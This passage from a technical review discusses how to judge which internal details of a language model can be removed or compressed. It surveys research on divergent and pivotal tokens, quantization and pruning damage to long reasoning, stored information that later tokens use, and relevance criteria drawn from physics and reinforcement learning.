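|---|---|---|---|
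| Mathematics | 2.9 million | 6.8% | 2.8% |
| Coding | 3.2 million | 10.3% | 4.7% |
| Question answering | 1.4 million | 20.2% | 9.7% |
| All | 7.6 million | 10.8% | 4.9% |

More than half of the differences were neutral. Yet the two models gave different final answers on 45 percent of questions from AIME, an American mathematics contest. This is the gap between their accuracies, 57 and 12 percent, and is probably a minimum because the models can also give different wrong answers. The large model's AIME answers averaged about 15,000 tokens, so at a rate of 2.8 percent, the small model's choice would have changed the argument in about 400 places per answer.

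Fu and colleagues also tested whether the distinction is useful. They trained a small network to predict divergent tokens while the small model was writing and have the large model write those tokens instead. The combination solved 55 percent of AIME problems, with the large model writing 12.4 percent of the tokens. When they trained the network to hand every differing token to the large model, including neutral ones, accuracy was 40 percent, although the large model wrote slightly more of the text. Many of the tokens it wrote replaced neutral ones, which didn't improve the answers.

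The labels are based on continuations that stop at the end of a sentence. If each continuation ran to the final answer, accepting the neutral tokens would provably preserve quality, because the large model could still reach an equally good answer after every accepted token. That would require thousands of extra tokens per label. Stopping at the end of the sentence avoids this, but it misses a choice of notation that causes confusion a page later. It also counts a slip as divergent even if the model would have corrected it in the next sentence. In a check on 17 AIME problems that the large model had solved, 16 were still solved when the small model supplied every token except the divergent ones. The result is encouraging, but 17 problems are too few to show how often the shortcut fails.

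The large model also writes both continuations, so a neutral label means that the large model can carry on from the small model's token. A researcher who wants to use a simplified model alone would also need to test whether the simplified model can carry on from that token. Since Fu and colleagues assume greedy decoding, their method would label the choice between harmful and harmless actions as identical.

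### Uncertain tokens and pivotal tokens

One way to avoid testing every changed token is to look for places where the model is uncertain. Entropy, the sum of −*p* ln *p* over all possible next tokens, measures this uncertainty and is zero when the model is certain. In the R2R data, the small model's average entropy was 3.8 times higher at divergent tokens than elsewhere.

In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured entropy at over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote in answer to AIME problems. Half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and a fifth had an entropy above 0.672. The tokens with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however" and "suppose", which often start a new line of argument. Those with the lowest mostly completed a word, a formula or a piece of code. Accuracy fell much more when sampling was made less random only at the high-entropy tokens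 than when it was made less random only at the others.

They then trained models by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and let only the most uncertain fifth of tokens contribute to the updates. Compared with training on all tokens, the results were about as good for an 8-billion-parameter model and 11 points better on AIME 2025 for a 32-billion-parameter model. Training on only the other 80 percent gave markedly worse results. These experiments show which tokens are useful for training, and those may not be the tokens where a simplification does harm.

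Most uncertain tokens do not set the direction of the argument. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that most tokens used for planning a solution have high entropy, but fewer than 10 percent of high-entropy tokens are used for planning. At many of the others, only the wording could vary. An entropy threshold can also exclude a decision that matters. The original model's choice between harmful and harmless actions has an entropy of 0.33, which would put it outside Wang and colleagues' top fifth.

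A pivotal token is one after which the chance of a good result rises or falls sharply. Finding one requires testing how it affects the result, and swapping tokens between two models does this for groups of tokens. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba researchers compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with versions of it trained by reinforcement learning. On text written by a trained version, the base and trained models' next-token distributions were almost the same at over 83 percent of positions for one training method and over 98 percent for another.

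The researchers generated answers with the base model but took the next token from the trained model wherever the two models' distributions differed by more than a threshold. They also did the reverse, inserting the base model's tokens into the trained model's answers. The table gives results on AIME 2024 for two training methods, SimpleRL and DAPO. The counts exclude swaps where both models produced the same token.

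| Main model | Inserted tokens | Tokens changed per answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8% | above 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 29 (5%) | 26% | below 8.3% |
| Base | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8% | above 44% |
| DAPO | Base | 173 (10.1%) | 45% | below 8.5% |

A small share of the tokens therefore accounts for essentially all of the difference in accuracy. The effect grew steadily with the number of exchanges, so it did not come from a single token. Most of the tokens inserted from the base model looked reasonable to a human reader, but they still led to wrong answers.

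This complicates the R2R finding that most differences are neutral. A token that looks like a fair alternative may still lead the model to a worse argument, and dozens of substitutions together may do damage that no single one would. R2R judged one difference at a time, with the large model repairing the text, while the exchange experiment let substitutions accumulate until the final answer. The paper measures differences by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which averages each distribution's KL divergence from the midpoint between them. The harmful-action example has a divergence of about 0.03, so it falls below the 0.1 threshold that several of the paper's analyses use to count a position as highly divergent.

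Changing the base model's internal activations at a small share of tokens can have a similar effect. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) paired base models with versions trained to reason. Where the two models preferred different tokens, they used a small sparse autoencoder to select one of 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step, such as checking a result, then added a vector for that kind of step to the base model's activations.

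For four models trained by reinforcement learning, this method recovered about 76 percent of the accuracy gap while altering only about 5 to 12 percent of tokens. The base version of Qwen2.5-32B rose from 69.5 to 95.5 percent on GSM8K, close to the trained model's 97.2 percent. For four models trained to imitate another model's reasoning, the method recovered only 11 percent of the gap on average, even though it altered a larger share of tokens. Venhoff and colleagues infer that imitation had changed how these models carry out the steps as well as when they use them. They acknowledge that their method might instead have failed to find suitable vectors.

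Control experiments show that the choice of positions matters. With changes at random positions, a 1.5-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than with no change, and the 32-billion-parameter model recovered 28 percent of the gap, compared with about 77 percent for changes at the selected positions.

### What happens to compressed reasoning models

Studies of compression provide the most direct evidence, because a compressed model is a simplified copy of the original and researchers can let both write long answers. However, these comparisons need a baseline for ordinary numerical noise. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) ran the 1.1-billion-parameter model TinyLlama in two common 16-bit number formats and got identical greedy outputs in only 41 percent of cases. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) changed only the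 type and number of processors and the number of requests handled together. Across these setups, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy on AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of up to 9 points, or about three of the contest's 30 problems. A difference of a few points in one set of runs is therefore weak evidence that a simplification did harm.

Some losses are far larger than this. In *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction*, Lucas, Behdin and colleagues (2025) found that pruning, which removes weights, damages reasoning more than it damages ordinary language modeling, and can make the model write longer answers. Standard pruning methods try to preserve the activations on input text, but a reasoning model mostly processes text it has written itself. Including the model's own reasoning in the pruning data reduced the damage considerably.

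Harder problems also reveal losses that barely show on easier ones. *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long–Short Contrastive Pruning* (2026) describes a pruned model that lost 1.9 points of accuracy on GSM8K, 3.1 on MATH-500 and 14.0 on AIME. Its GSM8K reasoning grew from 386 to 799 tokens, so measuring only accuracy would have missed most of the change there.

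In *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) compressed three Qwen3 models to fewer than three bits per weight, then trained them on fixed text to match the originals' next-token distributions by minimizing KL divergence. On nine question-answering tests that require no generated text, the compressed models kept 86 percent of the originals' performance. They kept 56 percent on GSM8K, where the originals' answers averaged about 130 tokens, and 27 percent on MATH-500, where they averaged about 410. On AMC23 contest problems, with answers of about 3,200 tokens, the compressed models kept 16 percent.

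The longer tasks are also harder, so length may not explain the whole decline. But the failures suggest that errors build up during generation. The smallest model reached the length limit on 95 percent of MATH-500 problems, compared with 27 percent for the original model, and 70 percent of its answers ended in repeated phrases. Further training on its own text reduced the repetition to 17 percent and raised accuracy from 10.4 to 24.2 percent, close to the original's 27.2. This training also rewarded correct answers, so feedback on the model's own text may not explain the whole improvement.

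In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) examined which tokens quantization damages. Quantizing a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to 3 bits reduced its accuracy on MATH-500 from 85.6 to 47.0 percent and lengthened its reasoning from 5,200 to 23,400 tokens. In 139 of its 265 wrong answers, the quantized model had found the correct result and then abandoned it, compared with 19 of 72 for the original model. Quantization harmed larger models much less, and one with 14 billion parameters lost only 4 points on average.

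When both models read the same prefixes, KL divergence was highest at tokens such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", and lowest at mathematical symbols and formatting. It also rose with the original model's entropy (rank correlation 0.92). Lotfi and colleagues then lowered the scores of 50 words that express hesitation. Wrong answers fell from 265 to 194, and cases where the model abandoned a correct result fell from 139 to 58. The same change also shortened the reasoning of uncompressed models, so these improvements do not prove that the high-KL tokens caused the failures. Lowering the scores of the 50 tokens with the least KL divergence made reasoning up to 41 percent longer and accuracy up to 9.5 percent lower, so the answers also depend on tokens where the two models agree.

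Reducing KL divergence sometimes improves long answers. In *TempQuant* (Athmaram, Ma and Rao, 2026), a 3-bit version of Qwen3-4B solved only 24 percent of a set of mathematics problems, and 89 percent of its answers reached the length limit. Athmaram and colleagues changed only how the program sampled tokens, choosing the two sampling settings that brought the compressed model's next-token distributions closest to the original's on text from both models. Accuracy rose to 51 percent. Most of the KL divergence came from the small share of tokens where the two models had different first choices. An average can be a useful training target even when a few positions account for most of it.

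The same average may still not identify which internal details matter. *Lost in Rounding* (Weng, Chen and Liu, 2026) studies models in which some layers keep a running state, a set of numbers updated after every token. Storing this state in a 16-bit format rounds it at each step. If an update is too small, rounding to the nearest value erases it, and the errors can accumulate in one direction. In Qwen3.5-9B, this reduced accuracy on 590 mathematics problems from 85.6 to 70.8 percent, and nearly twice as many answers reached the limit of 32,000 tokens. On all 112 problems that the model no longer solved, its answer had reached the limit. With a limit of 128,000 tokens, the gap shrank to 7 points, and most of the answers that still did not finish were repeating the same text. Rounding up or down at random, with probabilities that make the errors average out, restored the original accuracy without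 using more memory.

In another model, Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, rounding the state made answers about 20 percent longer. Weng and colleagues divided the heads that hold the state into eight equal groups and measured how much each contributed to the KL divergence on fixed text. Correcting the rounding in the two groups that contributed most did not remove the extra length. Correcting a different quarter of the heads, in which the state fades at an intermediate rate, removed essentially all of it. The comparison is not exact, because the researchers stored the selected heads at 32-bit precision in the KL test but used random rounding in the generation test. Still, using fixed-text KL to choose which heads of Nemotron-Nano to store precisely would have protected the wrong ones. In two other models, the effect was spread across the heads, and no small group explained it.

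## Checking for information that is stored now and used later

In Nemotron-Nano, rounding caused damage through the running state. In a model without a running state, errors can persist in the stored activations, which are the keys and values that later positions use. Removing a detail can therefore cause harm hundreds or thousands of tokens later, even if it doesn't change the next prediction.

### Two routes to later text

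Editing an activation at one position can change the next-token distribution there, and so change which token the program samples. It can also change the keys and values that higher layers compute at that position, and later positions use these altered keys and values even if the sampled token is the same. An edit in an early layer can affect the keys and values of all the layers above it, while an edit after the last attention layer can affect later text only through the sampled token.

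A score at the edited position measures only the change to the next-token distribution. To measure the effect of the stored activations, the researcher can keep the text fixed and compare the original and edited models' predictions at later positions. Since both models read the same tokens, any difference in these predictions must come through the stored activations. A rollout, in which the edited model continues to the end of the task, includes both effects but does not separate them.

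A text made of three-bit groups shows how much a score at the edited position can miss. The first two bits in each group are random, and the third is their exclusive-or (1 if they differ, 0 if they match). A model that has learned this rule can only guess the second bit but predicts the third with certainty. Suppose a researcher erases every trace of the first bit from the stored activations after the model has read it.

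| Bit to predict | Original's probability for the correct bit | Simplified model's probability | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Third | 1 | 0.5 | 0.69 |

The erasure doesn't increase the loss at the second bit, because the first bit contains no information about it. At the third, the simplified model has only one of the two bits it needs and can do no better than chance, which raises the loss by ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If the model generates the text itself, half of its groups will break the rule. Each bit and each pair of bits will still occur with the right frequency, so simple statistics of the output would not reveal the fault.

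A score averaged over all positions can reveal the error only if the test text includes the later use. The score is exactly zero if every test passage stops after the second bit, or if the passages are 500 tokens long and the model needs the information after 3,000. Even when the text includes the later use, averaging can hide the error. If the model needs the bit once in 10,000 tokens, the average is about 0.00007 nats, roughly the same as in the earlier example of the harmful action. In an agent's run, that bit could be whether the user wants to keep a file.

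The example assumes that no other copy of the bit exists. In a real model, other positions may hold the same information, or the model may be able to recompute it from the earlier text. Erasing a redundant copy harms neither nearby nor distant predictions. After finding information in an activation, the researcher therefore also has to test whether later positions read it from there.

### Belief states

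Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for such information in small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They trained the transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model is a process that moves between hidden states with fixed probabilities and emits a token at each move. An observer who sees only the tokens can at best work out how probable each hidden state is. This set of probabilities is the belief state. After token *x*, the observer updates the belief *η* to

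*η*′ = *ηT*⁽ˣ⁾ / (*ηT*⁽ˣ⁾**1**).

Entry (*i*, *j*) of the matrix *T*⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that a process in state *i* emits *x* and moves to state *j*. The denominator is the total probability of *x*, and dividing by it makes the new beliefs add up to 1.

Two belief states can give the same prediction for the next token and different predictions for the one after it. One process in the paper endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. An observer who doesn't know where the cycle began and sees "01" can be sure that the random bit comes next. After "10", the next token is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. In both cases the next token is 0 with probability one half, but the token after that is certain to be 0 if the observer saw "01" and has a one-quarter probability of being 0 if the observer saw "10". If two texts lead to the same belief state, every possible future has the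 same probability after either one, which suggests that a simplified model may merge the two texts.

In their main test of this difference, Shai and colleagues used a stream of the three-bit groups described above, with nothing to mark where each group begins. The process has 36 belief states, many of which share a next-token distribution. They fitted a linear regression from the transformer's activations to the belief states and measured the distances between the resulting internal representations. These distances closely matched those between the true belief states (R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) but only poorly matched those between next-token predictions (R² of 0.31). The transformer therefore kept distinctions that it did not need to predict the next token.

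The belief states appeared only when Shai and colleagues combined the activations of all layers. The last layer, which produces the next-token distribution, no longer contained all the distinctions. Comparing two models only at their last layer could therefore miss that one has lost information that later positions would otherwise read from lower layers. But these were small networks trained on a single artificial process, and a regression shows only that information is present.

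Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, extended the test to six open language models with up to 9 billion parameters. They gave each model 20,000 letters generated by one of 40 hidden Markov models and fitted regressions to predict the belief states from its activations. At the best layer, R² was between 0.83 and 0.99. For two of the four families of processes, the activations predicted the belief state better than the true next-token probabilities did, so the activations contained information that the next prediction didn't need.

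Balcells and colleagues also replaced the belief state in the activations at the last ten positions. The models' next-token predictions moved towards those that the new belief implied, while inserting a random belief had no such effect. However, a belief state also determines the next-token distribution, so the part of the edit that changed this distribution could explain the whole result. They therefore tried edits that left the next-token distribution unchanged. Later layers still contained the altered belief, but it remains unresolved whether that belief influences predictions at later tokens. In some models, when the edit was made in an early layer, later layers tended to restore the original prediction.

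### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Training on next-token prediction can make a model store information that helps it predict later tokens rather than the immediate next one. The loss at position 50 depends on activations at position 10, because attention reads them. Training therefore adjusts the computation at position 10 partly to reduce the loss at position 50.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two ways earlier activations can become useful later. In pre-caching, the model learns to compute something that does not help with the next token but will help with a later one. In the rival account, called breadcrumbs, whatever helps most with the next token also happens to help later. This difference affects how a researcher should test a simplification. Removing breadcrumbs should usually worsen the score at the edited position because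 they have an immediate use, but removing pre-cached information may leave that score unchanged.

Wu and colleagues use myopic training to distinguish pre-caching, where a model prepares information for later positions, from the reuse of information it computed for the current prediction. Myopic training prevents the loss at one position from adjusting the activations at earlier positions, so the model can still read stored activations but is never trained to prepare them for later use. The myopia gap, which is the difference in loss between a myopic model and an ordinary one, measures how much the ordinary model gains from pre-caching.

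They first built a task that requires pre-caching. At each position, a two-layer network receives a random number *x*. Usually it only has to return *x*, but with probability *p* it must return the sum of sin(10*x*) over the previous ten numbers. Such a small network can't easily compute ten sines at once, but it can easily compute one at each position and store it. When *p* is 0.01, there is a 90 percent chance that the network will never need a given sine. Ordinary training still taught the network to store these rarely used values. Its loss was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic network and 1.26 for always answering zero.

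Pre-caching made much less difference on ordinary text. A 124-million-parameter model with the GPT-2 architecture reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not read earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept 94 percent of the benefit of reading them. Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what small models do. In the Pythia models they tested, which had up to 2.8 billion parameters, pre-caching became more important as the models grew.

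These experiments used sequences of only 64 tokens, so they could not detect information that a model stores for longer. The myopia gap is also an average loss on fixed text, so information that a model rarely needs would hardly change it. The small gap shows that most predictions in short passages do not depend on pre-caching, but a few important ones still might.

### Why models learn features with no immediate use

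Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, traced individual features back to the training signal that produced them. For an activation at a given layer and position, they divide the gradient, the signal that adjusts the model's weights, into three parts that add up to the whole:

- The direct part comes from the next token at that position and passes through the activation.
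- The pre-cached part comes from later tokens, whose predictions depend on the activation through attention.
- The shared part does not pass through the activation at all. The model uses the same weights at every position, so learning to compute a feature where it is useful also makes the model compute it elsewhere.

They trained each small model once and fitted probes, which are simple regressions that predict a feature from the activations. They then repeated the training with the same data and random seed, and measured how far each part of the gradient moved the feature towards its final form.

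One of these models learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. The probes can read the state of the board from its activations, although its training data did not include the board. At any moment, some squares have no effect on which moves are legal next. The probes read these squares less accurately than the others, and the gap widened in deeper layers. The table gives 95 percent confidence intervals for the contribution of each part of the gradient.

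| Part of the gradient | Squares that affect the next legal moves | Squares that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

For squares with no effect on the next legal moves, the direct contribution was indistinguishable from zero. The model learned them mostly because it uses the same weights everywhere, and to a lesser extent because of pre-caching. A researcher who judged a simplification by the next legal moves could remove the information about these squares without lowering the score, even though the squares may affect which moves are legal a few moves later.

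Rofin and colleagues also trained tiny language models on simple children's stories. Myopic training raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, a gap six times as large as the one Wu and colleagues found for GPT-2. Probes for parts of speech and other grammatical features worked about equally well in both versions, so the models did not need pre-caching for simple grammar. The different texts and model sizes may explain the larger gap. The gaps are also hard to compare because Wu and colleagues let the gradient from later losses adjust the weights that produce keys and values, while Rofin and colleagues blocked that gradient too.

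Retraining a large model in this way would cost too much, so for Google's Gemma 2 2B they used a test that needs only the finished model. They removed one sparse autoencoder feature at one position, kept the text fixed, and computed

*Q* = (sum of the KL divergences at all later positions) / (KL divergence at the edited position).

They show that *Q* approximates the ratio of the pre-cached to the direct part of the gradient near the end of training, and it is also a practical way to compare the two routes. In the three-bit example, *Q* is infinite. But *Q* can also be large when both effects are tiny, so a researcher should report the two divergences as well as their ratio. Features for code and other formal text were more likely than others to have a very high or very low *Q*.

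Finally, Rofin and colleagues asked whether features with a high *Q* make future tokens predictable. They trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five positions further ahead from a single activation, and measured how closely each feature's direction matched the directions the maps used. At every distance, the match was weaker for features with a higher *Q*. They regard this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs, since future tokens are readable mainly from features that also help with the present one. Decoding future tokens is therefore a poor way to look for stored information, because it tends to find features whose removal would already change the score at the edited position.

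### Planning within a text

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, also reject decoding as evidence of planning. If a model writes out the even numbers, a probe can predict many of its future tokens, although the task requires no plan. They therefore require the model to have an internal representation of a later word that causes it both to write that word (forward planning) and to write a context that leads up to it (backward planning). *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) similarly contrasts planning with improvisation, in which a model writing a rhyme chooses the rhyming word only when it reaches the end of the line.

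How far ahead the information reaches depends on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small models and compressed their activations on a prompt into a short code. They then measured how much information the code shared with the model's state at each later token. For sentences from an artificial grammar, the shared information fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. When the models had to find a short path between two points in a graph, the code held more information about the second intermediate point than about the first.

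Each network had two correct paths and one incorrect one. After a prompt that the model solved by one correct path, the activations shared 7.6 times as much information with the other correct path as with the incorrect one. For longer paths, the ratio was 1.45. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did not test whether the model used this information. *Before the Choice* (2026) lists three possible explanations for such signals. The activations may describe how the environment is connected, the model may have computed where each option leads, or the decoder may have learned to reconstruct the answer itself. If the model does use the information, losing it could affect runs where sampling leads to the other path.

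The choice between "a" and "an" provides causal evidence over a very short distance. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) reports that when a probe read late-layer activations at the point of choice, its top five guesses included the word after the article about 90 percent of the time. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether models use this information on unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". In Qwen-3 14B, features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote "an". Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it more likely in examples that a model had got wrong.

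A score at the edited position would detect the loss of these features when the correct article is "an", because the later word changes the next token. When the correct article was "a", which the models favored anyway, similar features were present, but removing them had almost no effect on the article. Judged by this score, they would seem dispensable. But these ablations measured only the article, so they do not show whether the model needs the features for the noun.

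Rhyming verse can show whether a model stores information over a longer interval, from the start of a line to its last word. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. Suppressing them and adding a feature for "green" changed the final word, but only when the researchers made the edit at the line break. Suppressing "rabbit" also changed words in the middle of the line to suit a different ending, as must happen if the model works backward from a planned final word.

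In 25 other poems, the researchers added a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with that word in 70 percent of cases. This shows that features at the line break can control the ending, but not that they normally do. The suppression of "rabbit" is better evidence that they normally do. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model does not always plan or because their method missed some features.

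Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested 14 open models from three families. They took activations from a prompt whose first line ended with a different rhyme, inserted them at one position, and counted how often the second line followed the new rhyme. The table gives results for the largest model in each family, with the activations replaced in all layers.

| Model | New rhyme after replacing the rhyme word | New rhyme after replacing the line break |
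|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Probes could predict the coming rhyme from the line break in all three models, but only Gemma-3-27B used the information there. Qwen and Llama took the rhyme from the word at the end of the first line, so erasing the copy at the line break should do little harm. In Gemma, the rhyme depended on that word until about layer 30 and on the line break afterward. Replacing the output of five attention heads at the line break produced the new rhyme 57 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for replacing the whole activation at the best layer. These estimates rest on only five pairs of prompts. According to Ma and Rui, *What's the plan?* (2026) had found by a different method that most open models of up to 30 billion parameters also rely on the rhyme word.

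Hanna and Ameisen describe how this works in the larger Qwen-3 models, up to 14 billion parameters. Near the end of the second line, attention heads retrieve the rhyming sound from the end of the first. When the researchers changed this sound, the 14-billion-parameter model produced the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, but the words before it did not suit the new rhyme any better. By their definition, this is forward planning without backward planning.

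A researcher who wants to remove detail has to preserve this link whether or not it counts as planning. In all ten models with at least 3 billion parameters that Ma and Rui tested, replacing the activations at the rhyme word changed the rhyme at least 42 percent of the time, even though the word that completed the rhyme came about eight tokens after the line break. But they did not measure the change in the next-token distribution at the edited position, so it is unclear how much of this effect a next-token score there would have missed. In ordinary text, their probes predicted the token eight positions ahead no better than word frequencies did.

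The clearest cases of stored information with no immediate use come from small networks trained on artificial tasks. Larger open models contain similar information, but the evidence that they use it later is limited to rhymes, where the delay is a single line. Experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma-3-27B show that a model can choose a word a line in advance. None of these experiments followed stored information through thousands of tokens of reasoning. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own text may favor planning more strongly, because the model has to continue from its own bad choices. If so, a simplification might remove more from a reasoning model than the small effects found in ordinary text suggest.

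## Choosing a definition of relevance over whole trajectories

A model can store information that has no effect on the next token but affects a much later one. Defining relevance over whole trajectories therefore requires specifying which later behavior to preserve, over what horizon, and how much error to allow. Four such definitions come from physics, the theory of random processes and reinforcement learning, and they can give different answers about whether even a single stored bit is relevant.

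### Relevance in renormalization

Renormalization removes detail from a physical system in repeated steps. In the Ising model of a magnet, each point on a grid holds a spin that points up or down. Each step replaces every block of four spins with a single spin that follows the majority, which produces a smaller grid for the next step. Some details of the original system matter more after each step, while others matter less.

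In *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group*, Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2017) trained a neural network to carry out steps of this kind on grids of 128 by 128 spins. If the magnet started below the critical temperature, at which it loses its overall order, its effective temperature fell further with each step, while a magnet that started above it moved towards complete disorder. A small initial difference from the critical temperature decides what the magnet looks like at large scales, so physicists call such a difference relevant. They call a detail irrelevant if its influence shrinks with each step.

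Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, want to apply this idea to neural networks. They stress that relevance depends on the scale and on what the researcher measures. They propose that before removing detail, a researcher should name one or more observables (measurable behaviors to preserve) and set an error budget for each. They list next-token prediction as one possible observable, alongside probes of safety-relevant behavior and structural properties of the activations. A detail that is irrelevant to next-token prediction may still be relevant to another observable.

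They also want a bound on the effect of everything the researcher discards. For an observable *X* and an error budget *ε*, it would have the form

|*X*(discarded detail changed) − *X*(discarded detail unchanged)| ≤ *ε*,

as long as the retained description stays the same. An ablation tests one such change, usually averaged over many inputs. The bound would cover every change confined to the discarded detail, including rare and catastrophic ones.

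This is a research agenda and does not yet provide guarantees. Greenspan and colleagues leave the necessary tools to future work. They expect rigorous bounds in toy models and under restricted conditions, but warn that the guarantees may weaken in real systems. They do not yet know what should correspond to distance in a network, though context length is one candidate. They also warn about details that physicists call dangerously irrelevant, which shrink under coarse-graining but still have a decisive effect on large-scale behavior.

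### Same future

One criterion needs no list of observables because it preserves all of them. Let *x* and *x*′ be two internal states, meaning everything a model has stored after reading two different texts. A simplified model may merge them, treating them as the same state, if

*P*(*y*₁ … *y*ₙ | *x*) = *P*(*y*₁ … *y*ₙ | *x*′)

for every continuation *y*₁ … *y*ₙ of every length *n*. This definition comes from computational mechanics, a theory of how random processes store information about their past. *Computational Mechanics* calls a set of histories that share the same distribution over futures a causal state.

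The causal states come from a series of increasingly fine groupings of histories. With *n* = 1, the condition groups histories that have the same next-token distribution. With *n* = 2, it splits some of those groups because their histories have different distributions over the next two tokens, and larger values of *n* continue the process. A score at the edited position can test only the *n* = 1 grouping.

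*Computational Mechanics* proves that causal states predict futures of any length as well as the complete history does, and that no equally accurate set of states needs less memory on average. In the process from the previous section, where the third bit in each group is 1 only if the first two differ, five causal states can replace the complete history if the model knows where each group begins. There is one state at the start of a group, two after the first bit, and two after the second, because the prediction then depends only on whether the two bits differ.

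An agent also receives inputs. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, study how to simplify the simulated environments in which researchers test AI agents. They merge two histories only if, after either one, the environment would respond with the same probabilities to every possible sequence of actions. The same condition works with the roles reversed, with the language model in place of the environment and user messages and command results in place of the actions.

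This version lets a researcher discard almost nothing about the text, because a user can always ask the model to repeat the conversation word for word. If the model can do this, two conversations that differ by one word have different futures, and the simplified model must distinguish them. The researcher can still discard redundant copies of information, as well as variation in the activations that never affects the output.

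The condition is also impossible to check in full. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ ten-token continuations, and some processes have infinitely many causal states. A practical version allows small differences and uses sampling to estimate the KL divergence between distributions over whole continuations. However, this measure also counts harmless differences, such as the choice between two synonyms.

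A larger description is sometimes easier to understand than the smallest one. Rosas and colleagues show that allowing negative "probabilities" in a description of an environment can sometimes reduce the number of states it needs. The smaller description still gives the right probabilities for outcomes, but nobody can sample its internal states or read them as possible situations. A researcher who wants to explain a model may therefore prefer a larger description.

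### Information about distant text

Koch-Janusz and Ringel keep only what is informative about distant parts of a system. Their algorithm examines a small region *V*, skips a buffer around it, and compresses *V* into a few variables *H*. It chooses *H* to maximize

*I*(*H*; *E*),

where *E* is the environment beyond the buffer. The mutual information *I* is the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from learning the other. Gordon, Banerjee and colleagues (2020), in *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory*, add a price for memory and minimize

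*I*(*V*; *H*) − *β I*(*H*; *E*).

If *β* is small, the best choice is to keep nothing. As *β* grows, *H* begins to track one feature after another. In the Ising model at its critical temperature, the first is the overall magnetization.

For a language model, *V* could be the stored activations at one position, the buffer could be the next *k* tokens, and *E* could be everything after them. The researcher could then discard whatever helps predict only the next *k* tokens, such as the grammar of the current phrase. The value of *k* sets the scale, as the thickness of the buffer does in physics.

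Koch-Janusz and Ringel tested whether their algorithm filters out conspicuous but unimportant detail. They started with a model of dimers, which are short links that cover a grid, and added pairs of tightly coupled spins that had no effect on its large-scale behavior. The algorithm filtered out the pairs despite their regular pattern and recovered the variables that theory predicts. Networks trained to minimize KL divergence found entirely different variables. The parallel with language models is loose, because the divergence here compares distributions over spin patterns instead of next tokens. But the networks' result is an example of a good statistical fit that misses the variables governing large-scale behavior.

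Gordon and colleagues prove that, in physical systems described by a field theory, this compression keeps the same variables as renormalization does. They assume that each part of the system interacts only with nearby parts, but a word in a text can depend directly on another word thousands of tokens earlier, so the proof does not extend to language. Computing the best *H* exactly is feasible only for the smallest systems, because the number of possible configurations grows exponentially with system size.

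A more serious weakness for safety is that the criterion ranks details by how much they help predict later tokens. The subject of a document helps predict thousands of them, whereas an instruction not to delete a file may affect only one. If memory is limited, the criterion will probably keep the subject and drop the instruction.

### Same rewards and transitions

Reinforcement learning offers criteria that take account of what the researcher values. A reward is a number that scores what happens at each step. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, use an equivalence called bisimulation, which merges states *s* and *s*′ if, for every action *a*,

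*r*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*′, *a*) and *P*(*C* | *s*, *a*) = *P*(*C* | *s*′, *a*)

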